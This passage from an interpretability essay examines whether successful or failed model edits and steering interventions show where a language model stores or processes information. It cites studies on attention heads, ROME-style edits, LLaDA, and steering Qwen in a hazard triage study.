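In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with attention heads. They started from a method that uses probes to choose the 16 of a model's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers. Adding a suitable vector to these heads' outputs makes the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

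But the method computes each vector from the same data as the probe, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five worked about as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

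A successful repair helps locate an error only to the extent that the same repair would have failed elsewhere. Suppose an edit works 99% of the time in the layer that stores a fact and 96% of the time in other layers, which is close to ROME's average scores. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that this is the right layer by only 0.99 / 0.96, or about 1.03. The repair can work far from where the error began, as it can when the right answer's own output vector is added to the final state.

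### How much a failed repair says

With the same numbers, a failure would be more informative than a success, because it would multiply the odds that the location is right by 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25. But this holds only for a method that nearly always works in the right place. If a method works 10% of the time in the right place and 5% elsewhere, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. A failed repair may mean that the location is wrong, the intervention is poor or the model doesn't use the signal, and with an unreliable method we can't tell which.

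Park and Jo traced one failure to how they had computed their edits. In LLaDA, the edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers on a standard benchmark. On a second benchmark with longer answers, success fell to 59.5% for two tokens and 26.5% for four. The model often produced part of the new answer, such as "dance" instead of "trance". Park and Jo had computed each edit with the whole answer masked, but LLaDA reveals an answer step by step, so it soon reached states that the calculation had not covered. Including partly revealed answers in the calculation recovered much of the loss without changing the edit's location.

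The triage study has no comparable evidence that its methods work anywhere, so its 0 of 79 result is little evidence of where the model failed on the missed hazards. A simple start would be to reverse the steering on the 65 hazards that Qwen detected. If this stopped Qwen's alarms much more often than steering with a random direction of the same size, the model must be sensitive to that direction at that position. An unused signal would then be a less likely reason for the remaining misses.
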